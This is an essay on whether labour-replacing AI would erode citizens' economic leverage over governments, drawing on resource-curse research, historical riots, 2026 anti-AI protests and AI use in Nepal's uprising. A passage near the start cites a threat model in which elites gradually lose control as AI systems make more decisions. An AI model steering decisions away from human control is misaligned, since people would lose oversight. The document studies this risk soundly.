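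The paper describes three ways in which governments depend on people. Taxes come mostly from human work. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and the government has to limit the harm it does to the families they come from. Officials and judges soften the law by using their own judgement when they apply it. If AI did all this work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and elections might continue while having less and less effect on what the government did.

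In this account nobody has to plan a seizure of power. A government that kept people in jobs that machines did better might fall behind its rivals in war and trade, and a company that did so might go bankrupt. Each decision to automate could be sensible on its own, and many people might welcome the cheaper goods and quicker public services. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the human elite could lose control too, as AI systems made more and more of the decisions.

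Redistribution solves only part of this problem, in their view. If AI took people's jobs and the government supported everyone from taxes on AI companies, nobody would starve. But people would rely on the government for all their money, and it would no longer need any from them. A ruler could then punish a protester by stopping a payment. People who rely on benefits today already face some of this risk, though most can appeal to the courts and have relatives who earn wages.

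The argument about incentives is convincing, but being needed does not reliably give people power. Slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries. In Qatar, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work. The government could manage without most of its citizens' labour but not without its migrants', yet the citizens have comfortable incomes and the migrants have few rights. Employers can replace any one migrant, and the government can deport any who cause trouble. To get power from their work, people also need to be hard to replace and able to organise. This partly weakens the claim that rights come from economic usefulness, but it offers little comfort about AI, which would make almost everyone easy to replace.

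### Is AI income like oil income?

Drago and Laine (2025) compare the AI economy to an oil economy in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals are often worse governed than others. They argue that resource-rich states neglect their citizens because their wealth doesn't come from taxing people's work, and that labour-replacing AI would give powerful people everywhere the same reason for neglect. In an earlier solo essay with the same title, Drago said AGI would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense wealth to develop and only a few organisations would control it.

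The underlying idea appeared earlier in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series. The essay puts it in terms of labour and capital, which includes factories and data centres as well as money. It argues that as machines do more of the work, society has less reason to care about people in general, and those who already have power become harder to remove. This would apply even in a country where everyone had the same income.

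Political scientists have argued for about 25 years over whether oil makes governments ignore their people. If it does, the comparison between oil and AI is a strong warning.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic some years later. This held after he controlled for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy, and it wasn't limited to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations, all of which have close equivalents in an economy run by AI. The first is that oil governments could keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduced the demand for representation. The second is that they could pay for larger security forces. The third is that oil brought in wealth without moving people into the industrial and service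 jobs where workers tend to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed with Ross in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their main objection was that he had mostly compared countries with one another, and countries differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, and might have remained one without it. They therefore collected data going back as far as 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also compared oil producers with neighbours that had little oil, in case oil had prevented a democracy that would otherwise have appeared. They found no sign that resources led to dictatorship, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

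Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), which reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the effect depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a far larger share, and after that, oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. A test that averages over two centuries combines these later years with a much longer period when rulers received little of the money.

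Andersen and Ross seem to have the stronger argument, because the curse is supposed to work through the government's budget and they found it when oil money reached the budget. The question isn't settled, though. Many other things also changed in the 1970s, and some of the most durable oil dictatorships are neighbours with similar histories, so they aren't independent evidence. Menaldo has also argued that causation may run the other way, since a weak government that can't collect ordinary taxes has more reason to look for oil. At most, the evidence suggests that oil helps existing dictators survive, and it gives much less reason to think that oil destroys well-established democracies.

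Most of the income from AI goes to private companies, not governments. If that continued, AI would make a government independent of its people only as far as the government could tax or control those companies. If it couldn't, the companies' owners would be the people most free to ignore the public, and the government might need voters as allies against them.

Oil and AI also differ in how easily owners can move them. Von Knebel cites Carles Boix's theory that the rich resist democracy less when they can take their capital abroad, because voters then can't tax it heavily. An oil field can't move, so its owners have more to fear from voters. A data centre is almost as hard to move, but a company can copy its AI models to another country within hours and build its next data centre there. By Boix's logic, this would make owners more tolerant of democracy because voters could tax them less.

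The biggest difference between oil and labour-replacing AI is that oil replaces only taxes. An oil state still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and guard the palace, and strikes by Iran's oil workers in 1978 weakened the Shah's government. AI would replace those people too, so even a complete account of how oil reduces people's leverage would probably understate the effect of AI.

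### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it struck oil in 1969, all adults had had the vote for 56 years, and the country had a competent civil service and strong unions. Its institutions were strong enough to control how the oil money was used before that money could change them. Parliament put the government's oil income into a fund that is now worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident, and a guideline limits how much the government can withdraw each year. Norway is still among the most democratic countries in the world.

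Norway shows that good institutions can survive a very large windfall, which is encouraging for countries that are already solid democracies when AI income arrives. But the Norwegian government never stopped needing its people. Most adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, and the country still conscripts soldiers. The end of human labour would be a much harder test for institutions than a windfall.

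The Gulf monarchies are a closer match for that test, since they tax their citizens lightly and employ many of them in undemanding government jobs. They still provide for their citizens. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the region, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Von Knebel suggests that rulers of automated states might similarly provide basic services for their own security, and that such dictatorships could be especially stable because people would have reason to support them.

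The timing of the Saudi announcement suggests that fear was a major motive. The kingdom still relied on Saudi soldiers and police, and a discontented public would have been dangerous. In terms of the earlier illustration, the king was keeping people's share large enough that they would not gain by revolting. If machines pushed that minimum share towards zero, people would have to hope that habit, religion or generosity kept the payments going. Those motives might be enough, since a government with a thousand times today's income could pay every citizen well out of a fraction of a percent of it.

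### Could rights outlast their economic basis?

People often keep rights that they could not win again today. Retired people do no paid work and could do little in a street battle, but in most democracies they receive pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Shareholders own factories that they couldn't run or physically defend, and the workers and managers who run them generally haven't seized them. Usefulness alone therefore doesn't decide who has power. In both cases, many people follow rules about who is entitled to what, and each expects the others to follow them too.

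On this view, AI could even strengthen voters. Elected governments now must work through officials who may be slow, incompetent or opposed to their instructions. Machines that reliably carried out lawful instructions would make the voters' formal control real. Their obedience, which would protect a dictator from his soldiers, would also protect an elected parliament from its generals, as long as the machines followed the law and not one person.

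Retired people, however, have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and have parents to support. A public with no productive members would have no such allies. Shareholders benefit from a legal system whose police and judges also need their own savings and homes protected. If machines enforced the law, a few people could control its enforcement.

The record of democracies supports both sides. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. It attributes this to parties, unions and other organisations, which invest in a democracy once it exists and fight to keep it. But some of those democracies collapsed in between, as Germany's did, and some of these returned through military defeat. Trade unions would also be much weaker if there were no jobs.

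von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues that counted 36 democratic breakdowns in the period since the early 1990s. Once a democracy had begun to slide towards dictatorship, only about one in five avoided a breakdown. Governments in all these countries still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. So economic leverage isn't enough to protect a democracy, and it would be optimistic to expect democracies to do better without it. They might still last for decades, because most established democracies are not sliding at any given time, but the public would have fewer ways to stop the slide once it began.

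### Ownership instead of wages

If income comes from machines, people could own some of them. Everyone might receive shares in AI companies, or a public fund could own part of the companies and pay everyone a dividend. In the illustration, broader ownership reduces θ directly. If the elite owned 60% of an automated economy instead of 90%, the citizens would own 40% without having to threaten anyone.

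People would keep their leverage only as long as the law protected it. Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly all residents since 1982. In 2016 the dividend should have been a little over $2,000, but the governor vetoed about half of the money to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Alaskans could vote against him, and his support collapsed before the 2018 election. People who received a dividend in a country without fair elections could not vote out a leader who cut it.

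Shares that people own personally are probably safer than payments from a public fund, because a government would have to confiscate them openly. Voting rights would also help, since shareholders could use them to replace a company's directors. But small shareholders can't stop production by selling their shares, as workers can by striking, because the company keeps operating under its new owners.

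Even owners who keep their property may lose influence, so ownership works best as a supplement to political power and is a poor substitute for it. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost its leading position to entrepreneurs. Landowners still had their estates, but other kinds of wealth grew faster. Citizens with a fixed stake in today's AI companies could lose influence in the same way if new companies overtook those firms. A broad fund that kept buying into new companies would protect citizens better.

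### Jobs that machines still can't do

AI may also leave some essential jobs to people for a long time. Von Knebel notes that skilled staff are still a bottleneck in developing AI, although AI has started to help with specialised work such as chip design. People in these jobs can have a lot of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

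Those employees used their power to restore their chief executive, and workers at other bottlenecks have also mostly pursued their own interests. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, closing ports from Maine to Texas, and won a 62% pay rise over six years. A later agreement also limited automation at the ports, but other people gained very little from either deal.

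Bottlenecks would also make it cheap to buy off the workers who were still needed. Suppose a company replaces 980 of its 1,000 workers with machines and can't operate without the other 20. It could pay each of them ten times the old wage and still cut its wage bill by 80%. Those 20 could stop production, but their pay would give them little reason to.

A bottleneck can also disappear quickly. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, they seemed to be in a very strong position because planes couldn't fly safely without them. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and those who hadn't joined the strike kept a reduced service running during the years it took the government to train replacements. An AI system that learned the same job could be copied to every control tower in the country in a day.

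## Will AI give people more reason to revolt?

AI will probably give people more to be angry about, but anger alone has rarely caused a revolution. By late 2026 few people had lost their jobs to AI, and the most visible protests against it were about data centres, not who should govern. AI that replaces human labour would create far larger grievances. Past job losses have led some people to riot and many others to give up, so it is unclear which response would be more common.

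People who argue that AI will cause unrest usually combine three complaints: people lose their jobs, a few owners take most of the gains, and nobody asked the public whether it wanted this. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, adds that AI makes it hard to know whom to blame. When an algorithm denies someone's benefits claim, the people who designed it may have made their choices months earlier, without knowing anything about the claimant. He calls this the accountability gap and expects the anger to turn towards whoever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or the builders of a data centre. The speed of adoption worsens the problem, because companies can adopt AI much faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can respond. People who see no lawful way to get redress are then more likely to consider violence.

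### Too many lawyers

Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history and has warned about AI, thinks poor people rarely make revolutions by themselves.

The first is popular impoverishment. Wages for American men without degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s, which he blames more on workers' loss of bargaining power than on technology. He argues that without leaders, these workers can do little except vote for populists.

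The second step is a surplus of people trained for elite positions. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Among new law graduates who report a starting salary, about a quarter earn around $190,000, about half earn around $60,000, and almost none earn an amount in between. Many in the lower group also owe $160,000 or more.

In the third step, AI takes work from these graduates, who have the skills and contacts to organise everyone else. Turchin calls such people counter-elites and points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. He expects a large shock within about a decade and says that past societies in this position usually had a revolution, a civil war or both.

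Many historians doubt that history is regular enough for this kind of forecast. Nobody can measure a surplus of would-be elites, so Turchin uses stand-ins such as the number of lawyers, and a different choice might give a different result. In his American data, political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and three peaks are very little evidence for a cycle. His 2010 prediction that the United States would become less stable over the following decade came true, but a prediction that broad could come true for many reasons. The point about lawyers is also weak, because lawyers are common among politicians of every kind. To show that a surplus of them is dangerous, one would have to count the countries that had too many lawyers and remained stable.

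Readers of Turchin's blog raised two more objections. The first was that America is ageing. Turchin agreed that the most rebellious age group is already shrinking, but he doesn't consider youth the main cause of instability. The second was that discontented Americans have no revolutionary story about a better future. Goldstone, whose work on revolutions Turchin cites, has since written that he understated the role of ideology. People also have to believe that their rulers are to blame and that removing them could work.

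Turchin uses horses as an example of powerlessness. Engines cut the number of horses in the United States from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, and the horses could do nothing about it. He thinks people are different because they have social power, but labour-replacing AI would take away much of that power along with the jobs. A displaced lawyer could still write a manifesto and organise a crowd, but there might be no workers to call out on strike and no soldiers to win over.

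### Captain Swing

The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, attacked local authorities and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents, often in the name of a fictional Captain Swing.

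Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830 and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared these locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. A parish with a recorded machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, compared with 13.6% for a parish without one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so soil affected where machines were used. Soil had no other obvious effect on riots, and parishes with lighter soil had not been more restless before 1830. In 1830–32, parishes with no heavy soil had about twice as many riots as parishes with only heavy soil.

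This method implies about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine. That is too high, because the roughly 600 recorded machines would then have caused more riots than took place. The records left out most machines. Only 11% of the parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had advertised one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

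Machines led to less unrest where people could find work elsewhere. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. These results are less reliable because they don't use the soil method. They matter here because labour-replacing AI would also take the jobs in the places where displaced workers might look for work.

The riots also had causes other than machines. The harvest had been poor, landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers used to keep animals, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Speaking to the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, where the question is why the forest was dry, because someone will always throw a match.

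The riots never came close to overthrowing the government. The army suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. But the riots may have contributed to the parliamentary reform of 1832, according to research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that Caprettini and Voth cite. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also reported that areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article leaves out this claim.

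The Luddites, skilled textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, also lost to the army. They destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months, according to Veilleux-Lepage. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The Luddites had a clear grievance and a lot of local sympathy, but most were fighting their employers rather than the state, and the soldiers obeyed orders.

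### Resignation in Marienthal

Losing their jobs made most people in the Austrian village of Marienthal less politically active. The village depended on a textile factory, which closed around the start of the Great Depression. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it in the winter of 1931–32, most families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging. Many cancelled their subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper. The researchers classed about 70% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 7% as broken.

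A single village can't show what a whole country would do. In February 1934, thousands of Austrian workers took up arms against the government, which defeated them within days. In Germany, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists in the elections before Hitler took power. The Nazis gained more from people such as shopkeepers, who had lost income but were unlikely to become unemployed.

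More recent research gives little support to the idea that joblessness by itself causes revolt. In a 2011 study of districts in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, Eli Berman and colleagues found that districts with higher unemployment did not have more insurgent attacks on government and allied forces, and if anything had fewer. One possible reason is that poor people will sell information about insurgents for less. Rural insurgents differ from crowds in a capital, but a simple link between unemployment and revolt should have appeared here too.

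The labourers of 1830 and the villagers of Marienthal may have reacted differently because the labourers still had work to defend. They also knew who owned the threshing machines and could get to them. In Marienthal the work had already gone, because of a worldwide slump that the villagers could not affect. If this explanation is right, AI would cause the most unrest while it was taking people's jobs, and less once they had been out of work for years. Governments would still need many workers and soldiers then, so the public would be angriest while it still had some power.

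### Jobs in late 2026

There was no mass unemployment for people to react to in late 2026. American unemployment was 4% in November. First-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in one week, the lowest since 1969, though Thanksgiving reduced the number a little, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Companies outside the technology sector, including Procter & Gamble and Allstate, had begun to hint that AI was behind some of their job cuts. Goldman Sachs thinks AI layoffs are only delayed, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

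SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get promoted. The survey hasn't been peer-reviewed, and people who never got a first job because of AI might not know it.

The most worrying research is about young workers in jobs exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones.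 Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, and more experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before many people were using generative AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings could be true if graduates who missed out on jobs exposed to AI took other jobs. In Canada, hiring of young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the opposite pattern.

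Turchin's third step requires large numbers of graduates with no prospects. These studies show at most the beginning of that. A graduate who has to settle for a worse job is also probably less dangerous to a government than one with no job.

### The backlash of 2026

Far more people dislike AI than have lost work to it, and much of their anger is about losses they expect. In an NBC poll from March 2026 that Veilleux-Lepage cites, unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly positive. Newmoney, a Greek business site, reports a Pew Research Center finding that 73% of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points in two years.

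Data centres have become a common target because they are the part of AI that is built near people's homes. In November 2026, protesters occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. They belonged to a coalition that had planned actions at 85 places across Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). The coalition wanted a halt to large new data centres until governments set stricter rules, and its complaints included energy bills, water, housing, jobs and surveillance. Some protesters damaged the site, and police arrested between 150 and 200 people, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026).

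Most opposition has been milder. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) found that most people arrested at data-centre protests by August had been peaceful and had broken only minor rules. But *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials in the United States. Data centres also create jobs, so the public is divided over them. *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October, partly because of data centres.

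A few people have turned to violence. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody died in either attack, and researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found no sign of a coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). In France, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in November 2025 (Lubrano, 2026). Many groups that campaign against AI have distanced themselves from the violence, according to The Soufan Center (2026).

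Neither of the April attacks seems to have been about unemployment. The note in Indianapolis was about a local building project, and investigators say the man in San Francisco had written that AI would probably cause human extinction. So violence against AI doesn't require mass job losses, and preventing job losses wouldn't necessarily end it.

Veilleux-Lepage raises the obvious objection to his own theory, that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. He replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it means his theory can't predict how much violence there will be. He doesn't claim that it can. He also warns that treating ordinary critics of AI as a security threat would make violence more likely.

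### From grievance to revolution

A grievance leads to protest when people agree on a demand and expect others to join them. Campaigns against data centres meet both conditions, because a council can refuse a permit and neighbours share an electricity grid. A 23-year-old who never hears back from employers has no obvious place to protest and may not know that thousands of others are in the same position.

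Scattered violence needs far fewer people than a revolution does. One person with a gun can attack a councillor's house even if everyone else in the city disapproves. So an increase in attacks wouldn't show that a revolution was getting closer, and it might make one less likely by frightening away people who would have joined a peaceful crowd.

The protesters' demands would have to change before the protests could become an uprising. The Amsterdam coalition asked governments for tighter rules, which accepts their right to make them. People would have to conclude that the government itself was the problem and that they couldn't vote it out. This is more likely if companies keep overriding local decisions. Veilleux-Lepage cites reporting that OpenAI joined a campaign for a ten-year ban on new state AI laws in the United States. But the accountability gap may also protect rulers, since people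 who blame a technology company may look to the government for help.

The protests would also have to become much larger. An unarmed campaign in the United States that matched the recent average of 1.3% of the population would involve more than four million people. It would have to unite people with different complaints about AI, including some who want it banned and others who want a share of the profits. The campaign would need better organisation than most recent movements have had, and to win it would still need soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders.

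### Would payments remove the motive?

If machines took most jobs, a government could pay everyone an income. In the income-share model, this discourages revolution by leaving people better off than they would likely be if they attempted one.

There is some evidence that money reduces unrest. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more riots, demonstrations and other unrest when governments cut spending. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan ran an experiment that offered farm training and supplies to men at high risk of joining armed groups, many of them former fighters. The men who received the offer spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. The effect was largest among those still waiting for part of their payment. People apparently behave more cautiously when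 they have a future payment to lose, so a regular income would keep the peace more effectively than a single gift.

But payments don't always prevent unrest. England already had poor relief in 1830, and the Swing riots happened anyway. In November 2019, Iran's government raised the price of petrol and promised to pay the proceeds to about 60 million people, but huge protests broke out within hours. Many Iranians had little reason to trust the promise, and they had other complaints about their government that no payment would settle.

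An income also wouldn't replace everything that people lose with a job. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people who felt their social status was falling were more likely to support the radical right, and that this mattered more than their economic position. Turchin's counter-elites would be especially hard to satisfy. A lawyer who expected to earn $190,000 a year and receives $20,000 from the government is still $170,000 short, and has also lost the chance of a political career. When a reader asked what to do with surplus elites, Turchin suggested, among other things, state-created jobs and, perhaps not entirely seriously, colonising the solar system. Payments would also do little to satisfy people who oppose a data centre near their home or fear that AI will kill everyone.

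Guaranteed income payments could even make protest easier. People who receive them wouldn't lose wages by occupying a square, so they could stay for months unless the government identified them and stopped their payments.

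## Can AI and cheap drones help the people who rise up?

AI can make it easier for a movement to record abuses, translate and plan, but nobody has measured whether this helps uprisings succeed. Nepal's uprising of September 2025 brought down a government in two days, and its organisers used very little AI. Cheap drones helped rebels in Myanmar capture towns until the army bought large numbers of its own. Governments can usually get the same tools as their opponents, so their effect depends largely on what each side lacked before.

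### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal held competitive elections, but the same three parties had taken turns in government for years. Jobs were so scarce that a reported 1,700 people left each day to look for work abroad, according to *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order* (Khilji, 2026). In the weeks before the uprising, videos contrasting the lives of politicians' children with those of ordinary Nepalis spread on TikTok and Instagram. One politician's child had built a Christmas tree out of Louis Vuitton boxes, according to *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026).

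On 4 September, Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli's government blocked 26 social media and messaging apps that had not registered with the authorities. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) reports that the government cited tax and regulation, but many Nepalis thought it wanted to silence criticism. The ban also affected people with no interest in politics. Money from workers abroad is worth about a quarter of Nepal's economy, and families could no longer reach those workers on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. VPN downloads rose by 8,000% within days, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*.

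Over the next three days, young people planned a protest on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Groups opposing the ban quickly grew to tens of thousands of members. Nieman Reports says Discord had escaped the ban, but Human Rights Watch found that the government had banned it too and people used VPNs to reach it. Protesters also put up flyers with QR codes, according to GIGA (2026), a German research institute. The movement deliberately had no leader.

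The organisers had permission for their march in Kathmandu on 8 September, and some planned to give the police flowers. Gyawali puts the crowd at 30,000, far more than the police had prepared for. At about 11:30 a.m. protesters pulled down the single barricade on the road to parliament. An hour later the authorities declared a curfew that few people heard about, and the police began shooting soon after. They fired on and off for about three hours and killed 17 people in the capital. Two more people died elsewhere. Human Rights Watch verified a video in which a bullet hits a 17-year-old in school uniform as he walks away from parliament.

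That evening the home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban, but footage of the shootings had already spread widely. The next day people of all ages came out. They overran nearly every police station in the city, looted weapons, and set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court and the complex housing the prime minister's office. Mobs beat three policemen to death. Army helicopters rescued several politicians, including Oli, who resigned that afternoon. The army didn't deploy to stop the arson until about 10 p.m. At least 77 people died over the two days, according to The Indian Express' *Gen Z protest deaths in Nepal*.

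On 10 September, members of the main Discord server debated who should replace Oli. Gyawali reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted, half of them for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. That is fewer than 4,000 votes in a country of about 30 million people, and some members lived abroad. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, told BOOM, an Indian news site, that the story of a leader chosen on Discord is a "dangerous oversimplification". The army chief had already invited prominent protesters to talks, and Karki took office only after the movement's representatives reached an agreement with the president on 12 September. The vote gave a leaderless movement a candidate, but she also needed the backing of the president and the army.

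Voters then confirmed the change in the election of 5 March 2026. More than 800,000 people had registered for the first time, over two-thirds from Generation Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). With a few results still to come, the Rastriya Swatantra Party had won 122 of the 165 directly elected seats. Its candidate for prime minister, Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old former rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, beat Oli in Oli's own constituency by almost 50,000 votes. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the party that student leaders founded after the 2024 uprising won only six of the 30 seats it contested, and Khilji notes that an old party returned to power.

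### What the phones explain

Digital tools explain much of the speed. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig took weeks to reach full size in 1989, whereas Oli resigned five days after banning the platforms. The tools also help explain why the shootings backfired so quickly. Gyawali says algorithms built to hold people's attention spread the footage widely. "It wasn't a deep political awakening at first, it was an algorithm," Tanuja Pandey, one of the organisers, told Nieman Reports.

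Such recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, but the protesters didn't control them, and a company could change them at a government's request. The organisers themselves are known to have used AI only in minor ways. Ayush Basyal, who helped plan the protest, said his team had tested memes on the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might catch on. The uprising would very probably have happened without this use of AI.

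Phones don't explain why the police were so unprepared, since the organisers planned on servers with tens of thousands of members, and Nieman Reports says some police officers' children tried to warn their parents. A government that used current AI to read those servers might have known days ahead how many people to expect. Something similar reportedly happened in Paraguay the same month. Organisers of a youth march there said officers had infiltrated their WhatsApp and Telegram groups, and the 300 to 400 people who turned up met about 3,000 police, according to Global Voices' *The flashpoint generation*.

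Phones also don't explain why security forces were largely absent from Kathmandu's streets while its public buildings burned. If the army had defended the government on 9 September with the force that Iran's security services used four months later, the protests might have ended in a massacre instead of a new government, even with the same apps and videos.

### What movements have tried with AI

Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard studies how movements could use AI more deliberately. The Ash Center's *AI and Democracy Movements Project* describes the lab's work on uses such as background research, working out who keeps a government in power, measuring public opinion and coaching activists on strategy. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) adds translation, legal documents and warnings of threats to a movement's security. The work began when Chenoweth suggested,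 almost as a joke, that the team ask ChatGPT how it could support democracy movements, and the answer was specific enough to start a discussion.

Most of these uses are still proposals, but a few groups have built tools. In 2018 a Russian group taught an algorithm to recognise the movements people make when they put a ballot in a box. They ran it on more polling-station footage than volunteers could have watched, and found hundreds of instances of people stuffing in pre-marked ballots. But the project depended on camera feeds that the government had chosen to put online, and the authorities stopped streaming them to the general public before the 2021 parliamentary election.

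Venezuelan activists used AI to get around censorship. Before the opposition's primary election in October 2023, many polling places were in private houses, and government pressure on the owners forced last-minute moves. A chatbot called Cheo told people where to vote. Picón's *AI-powered bots and electoral participation* reports that Cheo helped 26,300 voters, about 1% of the roughly 2.4 million who took part. For the July 2024 presidential election, another chatbot collected reports of interference from 2,004 of the country's 15,797 voting centres.

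Picón worked on the project, and these counts of use don't show how many people would have found their polling place anyway. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the 2024 presidential election despite strong evidence that he had lost, and his security forces suppressed the protests that followed. The opposition had enough information about the result, which its volunteers had documented with paper tally sheets from most of the country, but it couldn't force Maduro out because the army stayed loyal to him. He lost power only in January 2026, when American forces captured him.

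Other Venezuelans used AI against propaganda. Efecto Cocuyo, an independent news outlet, launched a WhatsApp chatbot to help people spot false stories, according to Latin America Reports' *How AI is helping to fight disinformation in Venezuela’s elections*. Such a chatbot might matter where the government blocks news sites, but it is unclear whether people who trusted the government's version would use it.

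AI could also help document abuses by sorting thousands of videos by time and place. In Nepal, Human Rights Watch verified 50 videos from the two days, but a panel concluded in July 2026 that there was no basis for criminal charges against senior security officials. The panel cited missing forensic evidence and said nobody could tell who had fired the fatal shots, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026). Better analysis of the footage might identify some of the shooters, but investigators would still have to preserve the bullets, and prosecutors would have to be willing to bring charges.

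No published study seems to have measured whether AI makes a movement larger or more likely to win. Chenoweth calls it urgent to find out whether these tools help or hinder movements. One fair test would be to offer a planning tool to a random half of a movement's local groups and compare their turnout with that of the other half. This wouldn't show whether the tool could help topple a government, but it would be better evidence than a count of messages.

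AI may harm movements as well as help them. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarises a workshop of activists, technologists and researchers. Most participants thought that refusing to use AI would leave movements further behind governments that already use it for surveillance and disinformation. But they worried that activists who rely on it too much might neglect the personal relationships that hold a movement together. Activists who type their plans into a commercial chatbot also give them to a company that may not protect them. And an AI coach would learn mostly from the campaigns of the past 125 years, so it might recommend tactics that governments now know how to defeat.

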